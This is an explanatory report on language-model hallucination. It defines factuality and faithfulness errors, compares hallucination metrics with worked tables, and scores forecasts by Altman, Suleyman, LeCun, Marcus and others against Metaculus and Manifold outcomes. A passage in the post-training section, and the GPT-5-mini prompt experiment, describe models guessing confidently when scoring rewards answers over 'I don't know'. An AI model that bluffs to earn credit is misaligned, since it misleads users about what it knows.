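# Forecasts that language models would soon stop hallucinating, or never could: how they compare with the record

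## What is a hallucination, and how is it measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Some of what they state is false, and these false statements, usually called hallucinations, read just as fluently as the true ones. Between 2022 and 2024, a number of technology executives and researchers predicted that hallucinations would disappear within months or a few years. Others held that nobody could ever eliminate them. Checking either prediction requires a definition of hallucination and a way to measure it, and the published measures differ enough to change which of two models looks better.

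### How a model writes

The unit in which a language model reads and writes is the token, a word or a piece of a word. An autoregressive model, the usual kind behind a chatbot, writes one token at a time, each in the light of all the text before it. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write for a passage of words w₁ to wₙ as

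p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁).

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of its training text, and each adjustment makes the actual next token a little more likely. The text doesn't label sentences as true or false. How well the model learns something depends on how regular and how frequent it is. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the text, and the capitals of countries are mentioned often. A private person's birthday may appear once or never, and other people's birthdays don't help to predict it. The model still learns that a date follows "was born on", even when it hasn't learned the correct date.

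In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model from China, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply had the right format, and a reader who did not know the answer could not have told it from a true one.

Post-training is the later training that shapes how the model behaves. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the ones they prefer, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences. They then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. This can reduce how often the model makes things up. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT, an early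 OpenAI model trained with RLHF, made things up at a rate of 21% on tasks such as summarizing, where the output should contain only information from the input. The rate for the older GPT-3 was 41%. Post-training can also increase hallucination if its scoring gives no credit for "I don't know" and so rewards guessing.

More recent post-training has produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models are still autoregressive, since they generate both the steps and the final answer one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it.

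### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by its stated source. Surveys of the field, including *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), call the first kind a factuality hallucination and the second a faithfulness hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. In the first, a model writes that "the Parisian Tiger" was hunted to extinction in 1885, although no such animal existed. In the second, an article reports that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says the regulator rejected it. Comparing the summary with the article is enough to reveal this second error.

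A statement can be accurate about the world but not about its source, or the reverse. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a document that says the 2024 Olympics took place on Mars. If a model reads it and reports that, according to the document, the Games took place in Paris, it has the correct location but misreports what the document says.

Bang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, define hallucination differently, as output that conflicts with the input (intrinsic) or with the training data (extrinsic). They treat plain factual error as a separate problem. If a model's training data ends in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, on their view it has not hallucinated, because it has repeated its data correctly. The distinction is useful to developers because the two problems need different repairs, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with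 Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts it. It is hard to apply from outside the company that trained the model, because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that the data includes Wikipedia. A user who gets the wrong Olympics has still received a false statement presented as fact, so truth is a better test than the training data for a forecast about models making things up.

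The kind of hallucination a model can produce depends on whether it has documents or search. Without them, it answers from memory, relying on what it learned in training. Its errors are then mostly false statements about the world, though it can also cite a source that does not exist. Kalai and colleagues note that book and article references have been a prominent trouble spot. When a model answers with search or documents, software adds the retrieved text to its input before it writes. Both kinds of error are then possible, since the model can misreport an accurate page or faithfully repeat an inaccurate one. A low error rate in one setting is therefore poor evidence about the other.

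### Abstention and calibration

A model abstains when it says that it does not know, or declines to answer. In practice, a reply can also fall between abstaining and answering. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum that includes partial abstention, such as a reply that refuses the question and then guesses the answer.

Tests differ in how they grade a reply that hedges but includes a wrong answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with one answer each. SimpleQA marks a reply incorrect if it contradicts the right answer, even with a hedge. For example, when asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, a model might correctly name Wout Weghorst but add that Virgil van Dijk may also have scored, though it is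 not totally sure. That reply counts as incorrect. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test from the company Artificial Analysis, is more lenient. In one example from its grading instructions, a reply that says it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, then offers two candidates, one of them wrong, counts as an abstention.

A model needs some signal of how likely it is to be right in order to abstain in the right places. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, and by asking the same question 100 times to see whether the most frequent answers were also the most accurate. Stated confidence and answer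 frequency both rose with accuracy, but the stated percentages were consistently too high.

A well-calibrated model can still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that gets every question wrong but is perfectly calibrated because it attaches 0% confidence to each answer.

### Four measures

Suppose that a grader has sorted the replies to a set of questions into right, wrong and abstained. Four numbers are in common use.

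- Accuracy is the number of right answers as a share of all questions.
- The error rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions.
- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions not answered correctly, that is, wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained).
- The net score is right minus wrong, per 100 questions. It runs from −100 to 100.

Jackson and colleagues use the first, third and fourth of these. They also grade some answers as partially correct, and they include those answers in the denominator of the hallucination rate.

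Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 60 right. Model B answers 60, gets 50 right, and abstains on the other 40.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | 40% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 20% |
| Net score | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 40% | 17% |

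A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts A first, but B is ahead on all the other lines because it gives far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate, the share of questions it didn't get right that it answered wrongly, was about 99%, compared with 33% for the newer model. The net scores, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, were −51 and −4.

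### What the hallucination rate leaves out

A model can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more or by knowing more. If B withholds 5 of its 10 wrong answers, it has 50 right, 5 wrong and 45 abstentions, and the rate falls from 20% to 10%. If B instead learns the correct answers to those 5 questions, it has 55 right, 5 wrong and 40 abstentions, and the rate falls to 11%. The second model is plainly more useful, but the rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, so accuracy has to be reported with it.

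Knowing more does not always lower the hallucination rate, however. If B learns 20 of the answers on which it used to abstain, and nothing else changes, it has 70 right answers, 10 wrong answers and 20 abstentions. Its error rate is still 10% and its net score rises from 40 to 60, but its hallucination rate rises to 33%. A model that never abstains has a hallucination rate of 100% even if it gets 99 questions right and one wrong, because the rate covers only the questions it did not get right, and it answered all of those wrongly.

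For the same reason, the hallucination rate is not the chance that a given answer is false. The last line of the table gives that chance, 40% for A and 17% for B. Confusing the two can make a model look more reliable than it is. In the first published results of Jackson and colleagues, on questions hard enough to need an expert, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, among the lowest of the models tested. But that 26% is a share of the 84 questions in every 100 that it did not get right, so it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 right ones. More than half of its answers were wrong, not the one in four that a user might infer from the hallucination rate.

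Sources use "hallucination rate" and similar terms for different measures. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for what this report calls the error rate. Bang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers as a share of answers given, and InstructGPT's 21% refers to invented content in tasks with a source. The choice of definition can greatly change the gap between two models. On one test by Bang and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B declined 57% of the questions and OpenAI's GPT-4o only 4%. By their definition, Llama hallucinated at a rate of 27% and GPT-4o at 45%. Recalculated as a share of the questions not answered correctly, the rates are 17% and 91%.

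### Penalties, long answers and instructions

The net score also reflects a choice to let one wrong answer cancel one right answer. If a wrong answer loses L points, a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0, a model whose chance of being right is q should expect q − L(1 − q) points from answering. This is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L), a threshold of 50% when L = 1 and 90% when L = 9. With L = 9, A scores −300 and B −40, so both would have done better to abstain on every question. A steep penalty may be right for questions about medical doses, and no penalty may be right for pub quizzes. Jackson and colleagues also concede that a model that never answers earns a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested. On the current version of their test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, a different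 model leads on each of accuracy, hallucination rate and net score.

Reference answers are sometimes wrong as well. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions have some defect, such as two defensible answers, so a measured error rate near 3% may be due more to flaws in the test than to mistakes by the model.

All four measures apply to questions with one short answer. A long answer may contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so evaluators usually split it up and check each claim separately. Bang and colleagues split one sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan into three claims: that it shows a chrysanthemum, that its background is white and that it is square. This method gives a share of supported claims, which can't be compared with a share of questions.

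How often a model abstains depends partly on the prompt. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice. Given only the questions, it abstained on 63.2%, got 20.8% wrong and got 16.0% right. When they added to the prompt that only correct answers would earn credit, it abstained on 1.5%, got 76.7% wrong and got 21.8% right.

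## What was predicted, by whom and by when?

Most of the forecasts date from December 2022 to the end of 2024 and come from interviews, conference appearances, newsletters and social media posts. They are usually a sentence or two long and rarely include a number or a way to measure the result. The table gives their wording in date order, with each speaker's position and interest.

| Date | Speaker and interest | Wording | Deadline |
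|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Gary Marcus, scientist and author; favors a rival approach to AI | "Fluent hallucinations will still be common, and easily induced" | Release of GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| March 2023 | Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist of OpenAI | "quite a high chance" of dealing with hallucinations "completely" | None |
| March 2023 | Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist of Meta; promotes a rival architecture | "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely" | None for the fault; 2028 for the end of autoregressive models |
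| 2023 | Reid Hoffman, founder of LinkedIn, as Marcus recalls it | Hallucinations would "go away in three months" | March 2024 at the latest |
| June 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years" | December 2024 to June 2025 |
| June 2023 | Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of the AI company Inflection | "largely eliminated by 2025" | Start or end of 2025 |
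| July 2023 | Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | "over time", models can learn to "distinguish fact from fiction" | None |
| August 2023 | Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic | "there will be some rate" of inaccurate prediction | None |
| August 2023 | Emily Bender, professor of linguistics | "This isn't fixable" | None |
| Late 2023 | Gordon Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses news ratings to Microsoft | In 2024 models would "begin to stop" making things up | End of 2024 |
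| March 2024 | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia | Solvable if the AI will "do research first" | None |
| April 2024 | Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, as Marcus reports it | "soon" | None |
| April 2024 | Raza Habib, chief executive of Humanloop, a language-model startup | "Within a year" | April 2025 |
| November 2024 | Huang | "several years away" | None exact |
| January 2025 | Marcus | Hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI" | End of 2025 |
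| January 2025 | LeCun | "Nobody in their right mind would use them anymore" | 2028 to 2030 |

### Forecasts of a fix

Sutskever spoke to the journalist Craig Smith shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. Smith had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it had credited him with awards he never won. In the transcript published by HackerNoon, Sutskever said he was "quite hopeful" that more training with human feedback would teach the model not to hallucinate. He thought this method had a good chance of solving the problem completely, but when asked, in effect, whether the model was really going to learn, he replied "let's find out". He gave no date. He doubted that the limitations of the time would last another two years, but he was answering a broad question about whether models understand the reality behind language, so the two years are not a deadline for hallucination.

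The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum described Sutskever as confident that the hallucination problem would disappear with time. C C (2023) copied the passage to a discussion forum in *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success*. Scoring Sutskever on the magazine's wording would hold him to a firmer forecast than he gave in the interview.

At a university in Delhi in June 2023, Altman said he expected the hallucination problem to be much improved in a year and a half or two years, "something like that", and that at that point "we won't still talk about these". He was replying to Ganesh Bagler, a computer scientist there who uses AI to invent South Asian dishes and who had told him that a hallucinated recipe was a serious problem. O'Brien (2023) reported the exchange for the Associated Press in *Tech experts are starting to doubt …*.

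Those two statements set different tests. A large fall in error rates would satisfy the first, but not the second if people still talked about the remaining errors. Altman also spoke of a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy, and said the model would have to learn which the user wanted, so he was not promising a model that never invents anything. O'Brien described the answer as optimistic but did not call it a commitment. Altman also made the audience laugh by saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anyone else on Earth did.

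In a post on X the same month, Suleyman gave a fixed date and used stronger wording. Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, quotes him as predicting that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025" and calling this "a big deal". Strictly, "by 2025" means before 1 January 2025, about eighteen months after the post, but many people would also accept the end of 2025, a year later.

In April 2024 Suleyman, who had moved to Microsoft, gave a talk at the TED conference. According to Gary Marcus, he promised that hallucinations would be cured "soon" but gave no hint of how. Marcus is a hostile source and quotes only that one word. If his report is correct, Suleyman repeated the promise without the date when his original deadline, read strictly, was less than nine months away.

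Gates was more cautious. In a July 2023 blog post on the risks of AI, which O'Brien quotes, he said he was optimistic that models could learn "over time" to tell fact from fiction, and cited a 2022 OpenAI paper as promising work. He gave no date, so the forecast could still come true however long it takes.

Crovitz made his own forecast, that models would "begin to stop" making things up, in a collection of predictions for 2024 published by Nieman Lab, a site about journalism. He reasoned that AI companies had every incentive to fix the fault because they earn money by licensing their models to businesses and governments that insist on accurate information. His colleagues at NewsGuard had found that ChatGPT and Google's Bard repeated false news stories from a sample between 80% and 98% of the time, so he was not relying on the quality of the models of the day. The wording of the forecast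 is lenient, because almost any improvement could count as beginning to stop, and at the end of the piece Crovitz hopes for elimination "or at least" a significant reduction.

Habib, a former Google research intern who founded the London company Humanloop, gave the shortest deadline of 2024. On a panel in London on 16 April, he argued that models are well calibrated until training on human preferences spoils this, and that the task was to preserve that calibration. Fortune reports that he answered "Within a year" when pressed on how long this would take. Its headline described hallucinations as "solvable" within a year, which is a weaker claim than that they would be solved. Habib also doubted that anyone needed a full solution. He said that people already cope with search engines that return links instead of an answer, and that models will have to propose "weird and novel" things to produce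 new knowledge.

In March 2024, at Nvidia's GTC conference, Huang called hallucination solvable. *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, by AleksandarK, quotes his remedy, that the AI should look for the best answer before replying. In November, in an interview at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, he defined the goal as an answer that "you largely trust" and said it was several years away. The two statements are compatible because he gave no date in March, though anyone who heard only the first might have expected a quicker result. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports the November remarks at length, including his statement that, in the meantime, "we have to keep increasing our computation". Nvidia sells chips for that computation, and doing research before every answer, as he proposed in March, also requires more of them.

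### Claims that no fix would come

In a LinkedIn post on 13 February 2023, LeCun wrote that human feedback could mitigate language models' tendency to make things up but could not fix it. He also predicted factual and controllable AI systems, but said they would not be autoregressive language models. A month later, Sutskever said human feedback would probably fix the problem.

In March 2023, LeCun took part in a debate at New York University on whether language models need contact with the physical world to understand anything. A blogger in the audience, muhtasham, noted his prediction that nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models in five years, or by 2028. In posts on X that the Scrapbox page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (Japanese for "autoregressive LLMs always err") reproduces, LeCun gave as his reason that small chances of error at each token accumulate over a long answer. He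 wrote that training could make the chance smaller, but a solution would require models that are fluent without being autoregressive.

LeCun repeated the five-year date at Northeastern University in May 2023. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023) includes the line that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic". LeCun also used the phrase "doomed to failure in the long-run" that day, but according to Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?*, he was discussing a narrower point, the cost of human feedback. He said that a few thousand paid raters could never cover all of human knowledge, and that the job would take millions of vetted volunteers, as Wikipedia does.

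LeCun therefore predicts both that developers cannot make autoregressive models factual and that people will have abandoned these models by about 2028. The two forecasts could turn out differently, because users might drop the models for reasons unrelated to truth or keep them in spite of their errors. In the notes from Northeastern, bitdribble also writes that a planner or a "chain of thought" (written steps like those of a reasoning model) on top of the model could solve the problem. It isn't clear whether this remark is LeCun's or the listener's. If it is LeCun's, his 2023 claim was a good deal narrower than the slogan.

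Meta, his employer, had invested in building autoregressive models, the technology he was criticizing. But he had also published a proposal in 2022 for a different kind of system, one that learns to predict how the world behaves, and he stood to gain in reputation if the field moved toward such systems.

Bender told O'Brien that hallucination was "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". On her account, a language model estimates which strings of words are likely. That is useful for spell-checking, transcription and translation, but a model that generates text is always making things up, and its output is true only "by chance". She allowed that developers might tune the models "to be right more of the time" than they were in 2023, but predicted that the remaining failures would probably be harder to notice, because they would concern more obscure matters.

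A researcher could test this last prediction by comparing errors on familiar and obscure topics. The claim that correct text is correct by chance is much harder to test, because it describes how the text is produced, and a model that made one error in a million answers would still fit that description.

Marcus (2022) made more specific predictions, listing seven in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* while GPT-4 was still a rumor. He expected the model to be a sensation ("I guarantee that minds will be blown"), but also to hallucinate often, make foolish errors that nobody could predict, and be too unreliable for medical advice. His reason was that OpenAI had, as far as he could tell, kept essentially the same architecture as in GPT-3. The first six predictions were about GPT-4 and could be checked once it was released. The seventh was that within a decade, and perhaps much sooner,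 the field would turn from enlarging language models to combining them with other techniques, and that trustworthy AI would come from more structured systems.

Reviewing his record at the start of 2025, Marcus listed factuality among the weak spots that AI "will presumably solve" someday, though not with current techniques. He has not said that hallucination is permanent, though people often group him with those who think it is. He disagreed with Suleyman about the date and the method, but not about whether a machine could ever be reliable.

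Although her company makes Claude, Daniela Amodei told O'Brien that she knew of no model free of hallucination. She explained that models predict the next word and will do so inaccurately at "some rate", but she didn't say how low that rate could go. Her forecast is compatible with Altman's prediction of a much better place and with LeCun's view that training can reduce the problem but not remove it.

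Shane Orlick, president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, said something similar in the same article. He was unsure that models would ever be perfect but expected them to keep improving. He had less at stake, because his customers liked the unexpected ideas that came from hallucinations, which he called "an added bonus".

### Bets and crowd forecasts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, replied to Suleyman's post with "Bet?" Marcus wrote that he had already offered to bet Suleyman $25,000 and had received no answer so far, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to double the stake. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who had founded the search engine Neeva, asked Suleyman for relevant papers and said that a model's output could be only as good as its input.

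Marcus then warned about the "fine print", saying Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" so that a model could still be wrong 20% of the time. Crovitz, who recounts the exchange, gives this figure only in Marcus's words, and Marcus did not specify which questions or answers it would cover. Most readers would take "largely eliminated" to mean errors much rarer than one in five, and the figure came up only when someone proposed a bet on the claim.

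The evidence for Hoffman's proposed bet is weaker. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), an interview by the news agency AFP, Marcus recalls that Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet him any amount that hallucinations would be gone in three months. Marcus says he proposed $100,000 and Hoffman declined. The article has no comment from Hoffman, and Marcus was speaking about two years later. If his account is accurate, this was the shortest deadline any prominent figure gave, and it passed by March 2024 at the latest. It would be unfair to hold Hoffman to exact words that come only from an opponent's memory.

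Refusing a bet is weak evidence of what someone believes. They may dislike the terms or the publicity, or they may have spoken loosely and not want to be held to it. Marcus did agree a bet on a different question around New Year 2025, with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. That bet covers a list of tasks for AI and runs to 2027.

On 12 June 2023, within days of Altman's visit to Delhi, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question that covered almost the same two years as his prediction. *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023) takes GPT-4 at its release as the baseline and 30 June 2025 as the deadline. A fivefold reduction is a much clearer target than Altman's "a much, much better place". In a copy of the page from December 2024, about six months before the deadline, 47 forecasters gave a combined estimate of 80%.

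The Metaculus question resolved as No. By then 65 people had taken part, and their estimate had fallen to 10%. On Metaculus's scoring scale, where a constant forecast of 50% earns zero, the crowd scored −85.7. These forecasters had no product to sell but had been about as hopeful as the executives, which makes it harder to attribute the period's optimism to salesmanship alone.

Manifold, where people trade with play money, hosted a market titled *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* Its creator quoted Bender's "This isn't fixable" as the claim to be tested. An early, undated trade moved the price from 33% to 31%, so traders were doubtful well before the deadline. In a copy from November 2025, the price was 8% after 708 people had traded, a fall partly due to how little time was left. The same creator opened a second market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem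 by the end of 2028?*, which was at 40% in February 2026.

The two sites' questions were about different things. A product that made a fifth of GPT-4's errors would have met the Metaculus condition, but many Manifold traders would still not have called the problem fixed. Several complained in the comments that they didn't know what "fixed" meant.

### What the forecasters said later

The longer span in Altman's forecast ended in June 2025. In the middle of that year, he said on OpenAI's new podcast that he found it interesting how much people trust ChatGPT, because "AI hallucinates". "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much," he said, as quoted by NDTV. He had said much the same about his own trust in the model in Delhi two years earlier, so his caution to users had hardly changed. He gave no measurement, and the error rate could have fallen a great deal in the meantime. But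 he had also predicted that people would no longer be talking about the problem, and he was still talking about it himself.

LeCun's deadline has not yet arrived, and he has moved it. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he expected a new kind of architecture within three to five years, between 2028 and 2030. The early end of that range matches his 2023 forecast, and the late end adds two years. He also repeated that nobody in their right mind would use the current models, but added "at least not as the central component of an AI system", as quoted in AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). Under the new wording, unlike the old, the forecast could still be right if an autoregressive model survived inside a larger system.

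LeCun has not softened his view of the fault itself. In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, he called autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" (LeCun, 2024). PPC Land reports that he used the same phrases in a seminar at New York University on 10 September 2025 and said that these models "cannot be made factual". By then the first reasoning models had been on sale for a year. He closed by advising anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, and presented his own architecture as the alternative.

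Marcus has reviewed his predictions more often than anyone else in the table. Soon after GPT-4 came out, he wrote that it was clearly better than its predecessors but had roughly the same limits. In that piece, which Communications of the ACM republished, he says that hallucination "remains rampant" when GPT-4 runs inside Microsoft's Bing. He supported the claim with an example rather than a count. Bing supplied search results, so the model was not answering from memory. Marcus later reissued his December 2022 essay with "GPT-5" in place of "GPT-4" and a few lines cut. He disclosed the reuse and said he had been "right on the money" the first time.

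Marcus's review at the start of 2025 is longer and concedes some errors. He wrote that he had been "flat out wrong" not to expect investors to put so much more money into OpenAI, and that his forecast of general disillusionment with AI in 2024 was overstated. He conceded nothing on hallucination, writing that there was still "no robust solution" and that his predictions about GPT-4 had largely held for every model released in 2024, with the seventh still pending. He then predicted, with high confidence, that hallucinations would persist through 2025. Marcus was grading himself, and the words "common", "robust" and "haunt" have no threshold, so a model that hallucinated half as often as GPT-4 could satisfy all of them. He also consistently set out the same expectation before each new model or year and went back to check it.

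Huang went furthest in the other direction when he told CNBC in February 2026 that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". Fifteen months earlier, he had said that largely trustworthy answers were several years away. At the time of the interview, Meta, Amazon and Google, three of Nvidia's biggest customers, were under pressure on the stock market over their plans to spend still more on AI infrastructure. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* calls the statement untrue and suggests that he probably meant "significantly less", or rarely enough that people barely notice. That reading would make it a claim about how often AI hallucinates, which a single false answer could not refute.

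## What would count as "solved", and how can such forecasts be scored?

Hardly any of the forecasters named a test, and without one both sides can claim the same results as a success. Two questions that opened on Metaculus on the same day in June 2023 were worded differently, and their outcomes gave both optimists and skeptics a result to cite. The one that required a fivefold reduction from GPT-4's hallucinations resolved as No. *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) has "2x less" in its web address, which probably means a halving. It resolved as 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and six months earlier than the forecasters' combined estimate.

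### What a fix could mean

The strictest definition of "solved" is that a model never hallucinates. A single confirmed false answer would disprove this, but no test could prove it, because a model that answers n questions without a mistake could still have a true error rate p above zero. The chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A perfect score on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 0.07%. Flaws in the test make it less precise than that, since a model that was always right could still be marked wrong on more than a hundred defective questions. The strict definition must also require the model to answer most questions, since a model that declines everything never hallucinates.

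On a looser reading, hallucination is solved when errors are so rare that users need not check answers. How rare depends on the stakes. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do exceeds the effort of checking. If a check takes a minute and an undetected error wastes an hour, checking saves time on average whenever more than one answer in 60 is wrong. For a drug dose the threshold is far lower. Any single figure is a judgment, but one wrong answer in a hundred is a reasonable limit for everyday questions. Wrong answers should be measured as a share of answers given, because those are the answers a user sees.

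By that standard, the 20% error rate that Marcus attributed to Suleyman is very lenient. Someone who asks such a model ten questions has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Accepting the model makes sense only if a wrong answer does no more harm than four right ones do good. In the exchange that Crovitz recounts, Marcus objected that nobody could accept this error rate from providers of news, biography or medical information. Marcus is the only source for the 20% figure, so it is fairest to score Suleyman against both figures.

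Altman's "much, much better place" and Crovitz's "begin to stop" require only that models hallucinate clearly less than before. Testing this means giving the old and new models the same questions with the same prompt. A halving of the error rate, with no loss of accuracy, is a sensible minimum, because smaller changes can come from how errors are counted. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measures how often models recommend software packages that don't exist. Correcting its method, chiefly by no longer counting some valid names as inventions, lowered the rates by about a fifth for every model, though the models had not changed.

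The baseline can also make a forecast hard to score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's accuracy on nine internal factuality tests, where it scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model. Outsiders cannot run later models on these private tests, and the accuracy scores are not error rates.

Altman also said that people would no longer talk about hallucinations. Press coverage, companies' own documents and users' complaints can show whether he was right, but the amount of talk is a poor guide to error rates. If ten times as many people use a product and its error rate halves, they will still encounter five times as many errors in total.

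Habib's forecast needs a separate test, because it was about calibration and error rates alone can't settle that.

### What "unfixable" could mean

The mildest claim of impossibility is that the hallucination rate will never be exactly zero. This would be true even of a model that gave one false answer in a billion, which users wouldn't need to check. Testing can't settle the claim, for the reason given above, so it has to be argued mathematically. Kalai and colleagues hold that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that a model could find. But they deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

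A claim that hallucinations will never be rare is much bolder. A low error rate on ordinary questions would refute it, unless the model got that rate by refusing most of them. A high rate in 2026 would not prove it, since a later model might do better. Marcus makes the narrower claim that current techniques will not produce reliable models, so success by some other method would not refute him.

LeCun's compounding argument implies that reliability gets worse without limit as outputs grow. A longer text has more chances for error, whoever writes it. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, a text of 50 claims has a 39% chance of containing at least one falsehood. Testing the argument therefore requires the error rate per claim at different lengths, as well as the share of long outputs with a mistake the model didn't correct.

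LeCun's prediction that people will abandon autoregressive models is about use, so we could score it by counting how many leading products still run on such models, regardless of their error rates.

| Reading | Closest forecasts | Evidence that would decide it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hallucinations | Sutskever's "completely"; Hoffman, as Marcus recalls | One confirmed false answer disproves it | None for Sutskever; March 2024 at the latest for Hoffman |
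| Users need not check | Suleyman; Huang's "largely trust" | At most 1% of answers given are wrong, on everyday questions | 1 January or 31 December 2025 for Suleyman; none exact for Huang |
| Clearly fewer than before | Altman; Crovitz | Error rate at least halved on the same test, with no loss of accuracy | December 2024 to June 2025 for Altman; end of 2024 for Crovitz |
| No longer discussed | Altman | Press coverage, company documents, complaints | December 2024 to June 2025 |
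| Never exactly zero | Daniela Amodei; LeCun | A proof, and whether its assumptions fit real models | None |
| Never rare | Bender, read strictly; Marcus, for current techniques | A low error rate on everyday questions disproves it | None; late 2026 for a provisional verdict |
| Worse without limit as outputs grow | LeCun | Errors per claim, and share of outputs with an uncorrected error, at rising lengths | None |
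| Architecture abandoned | LeCun | Which models run the leading products | 2028, or 2030 in his later version |

### Deadlines, probabilities and verdicts

Suleyman's forecast needs to be scored at both the start and the end of 2025, because either could be his deadline and models changed a good deal between the two.

A forecast that missed its deadline counts as too early if its condition came true later, and as wrong if the condition still did not hold in late 2026. Some forecasts are too vague for either verdict, because reasonable readings give opposite results and the speaker's words don't favor one reading. LeCun's prediction for 2028 is still open.

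Probabilities need different treatment because likely things sometimes don't happen. Sutskever saw "quite a high chance" of a complete fix, and one failure wouldn't show that his estimate was unreasonable. Telling good judgment from luck takes many forecasts by the same person. On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus awards 100 × (1 + log₂ p) points, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% for Yes earns about −132 if the answer is No. The crowd's score on the fivefold question averaged −85.7 over two years, which is what a constant forecast of about 72% for Yes would have earned. None of the executives gave a numerical probability, which this calculation requires.

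An undefined question also makes it hard to tell from a market price what traders expect. Manifold's market didn't define "a fixed problem", so traders had to guess both how models would perform and how the market's creator would rule. Suppose they were certain that errors would fall sharply, saw no chance of a near-perfect model, and saw an 8% chance that the creator would count the sharp fall as a fix. The price would be 8%, as it was in November 2025. It would also be 8% if everyone took "fixed" to mean near-perfect and saw an 8% chance of that.

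### Fewer errors than people make

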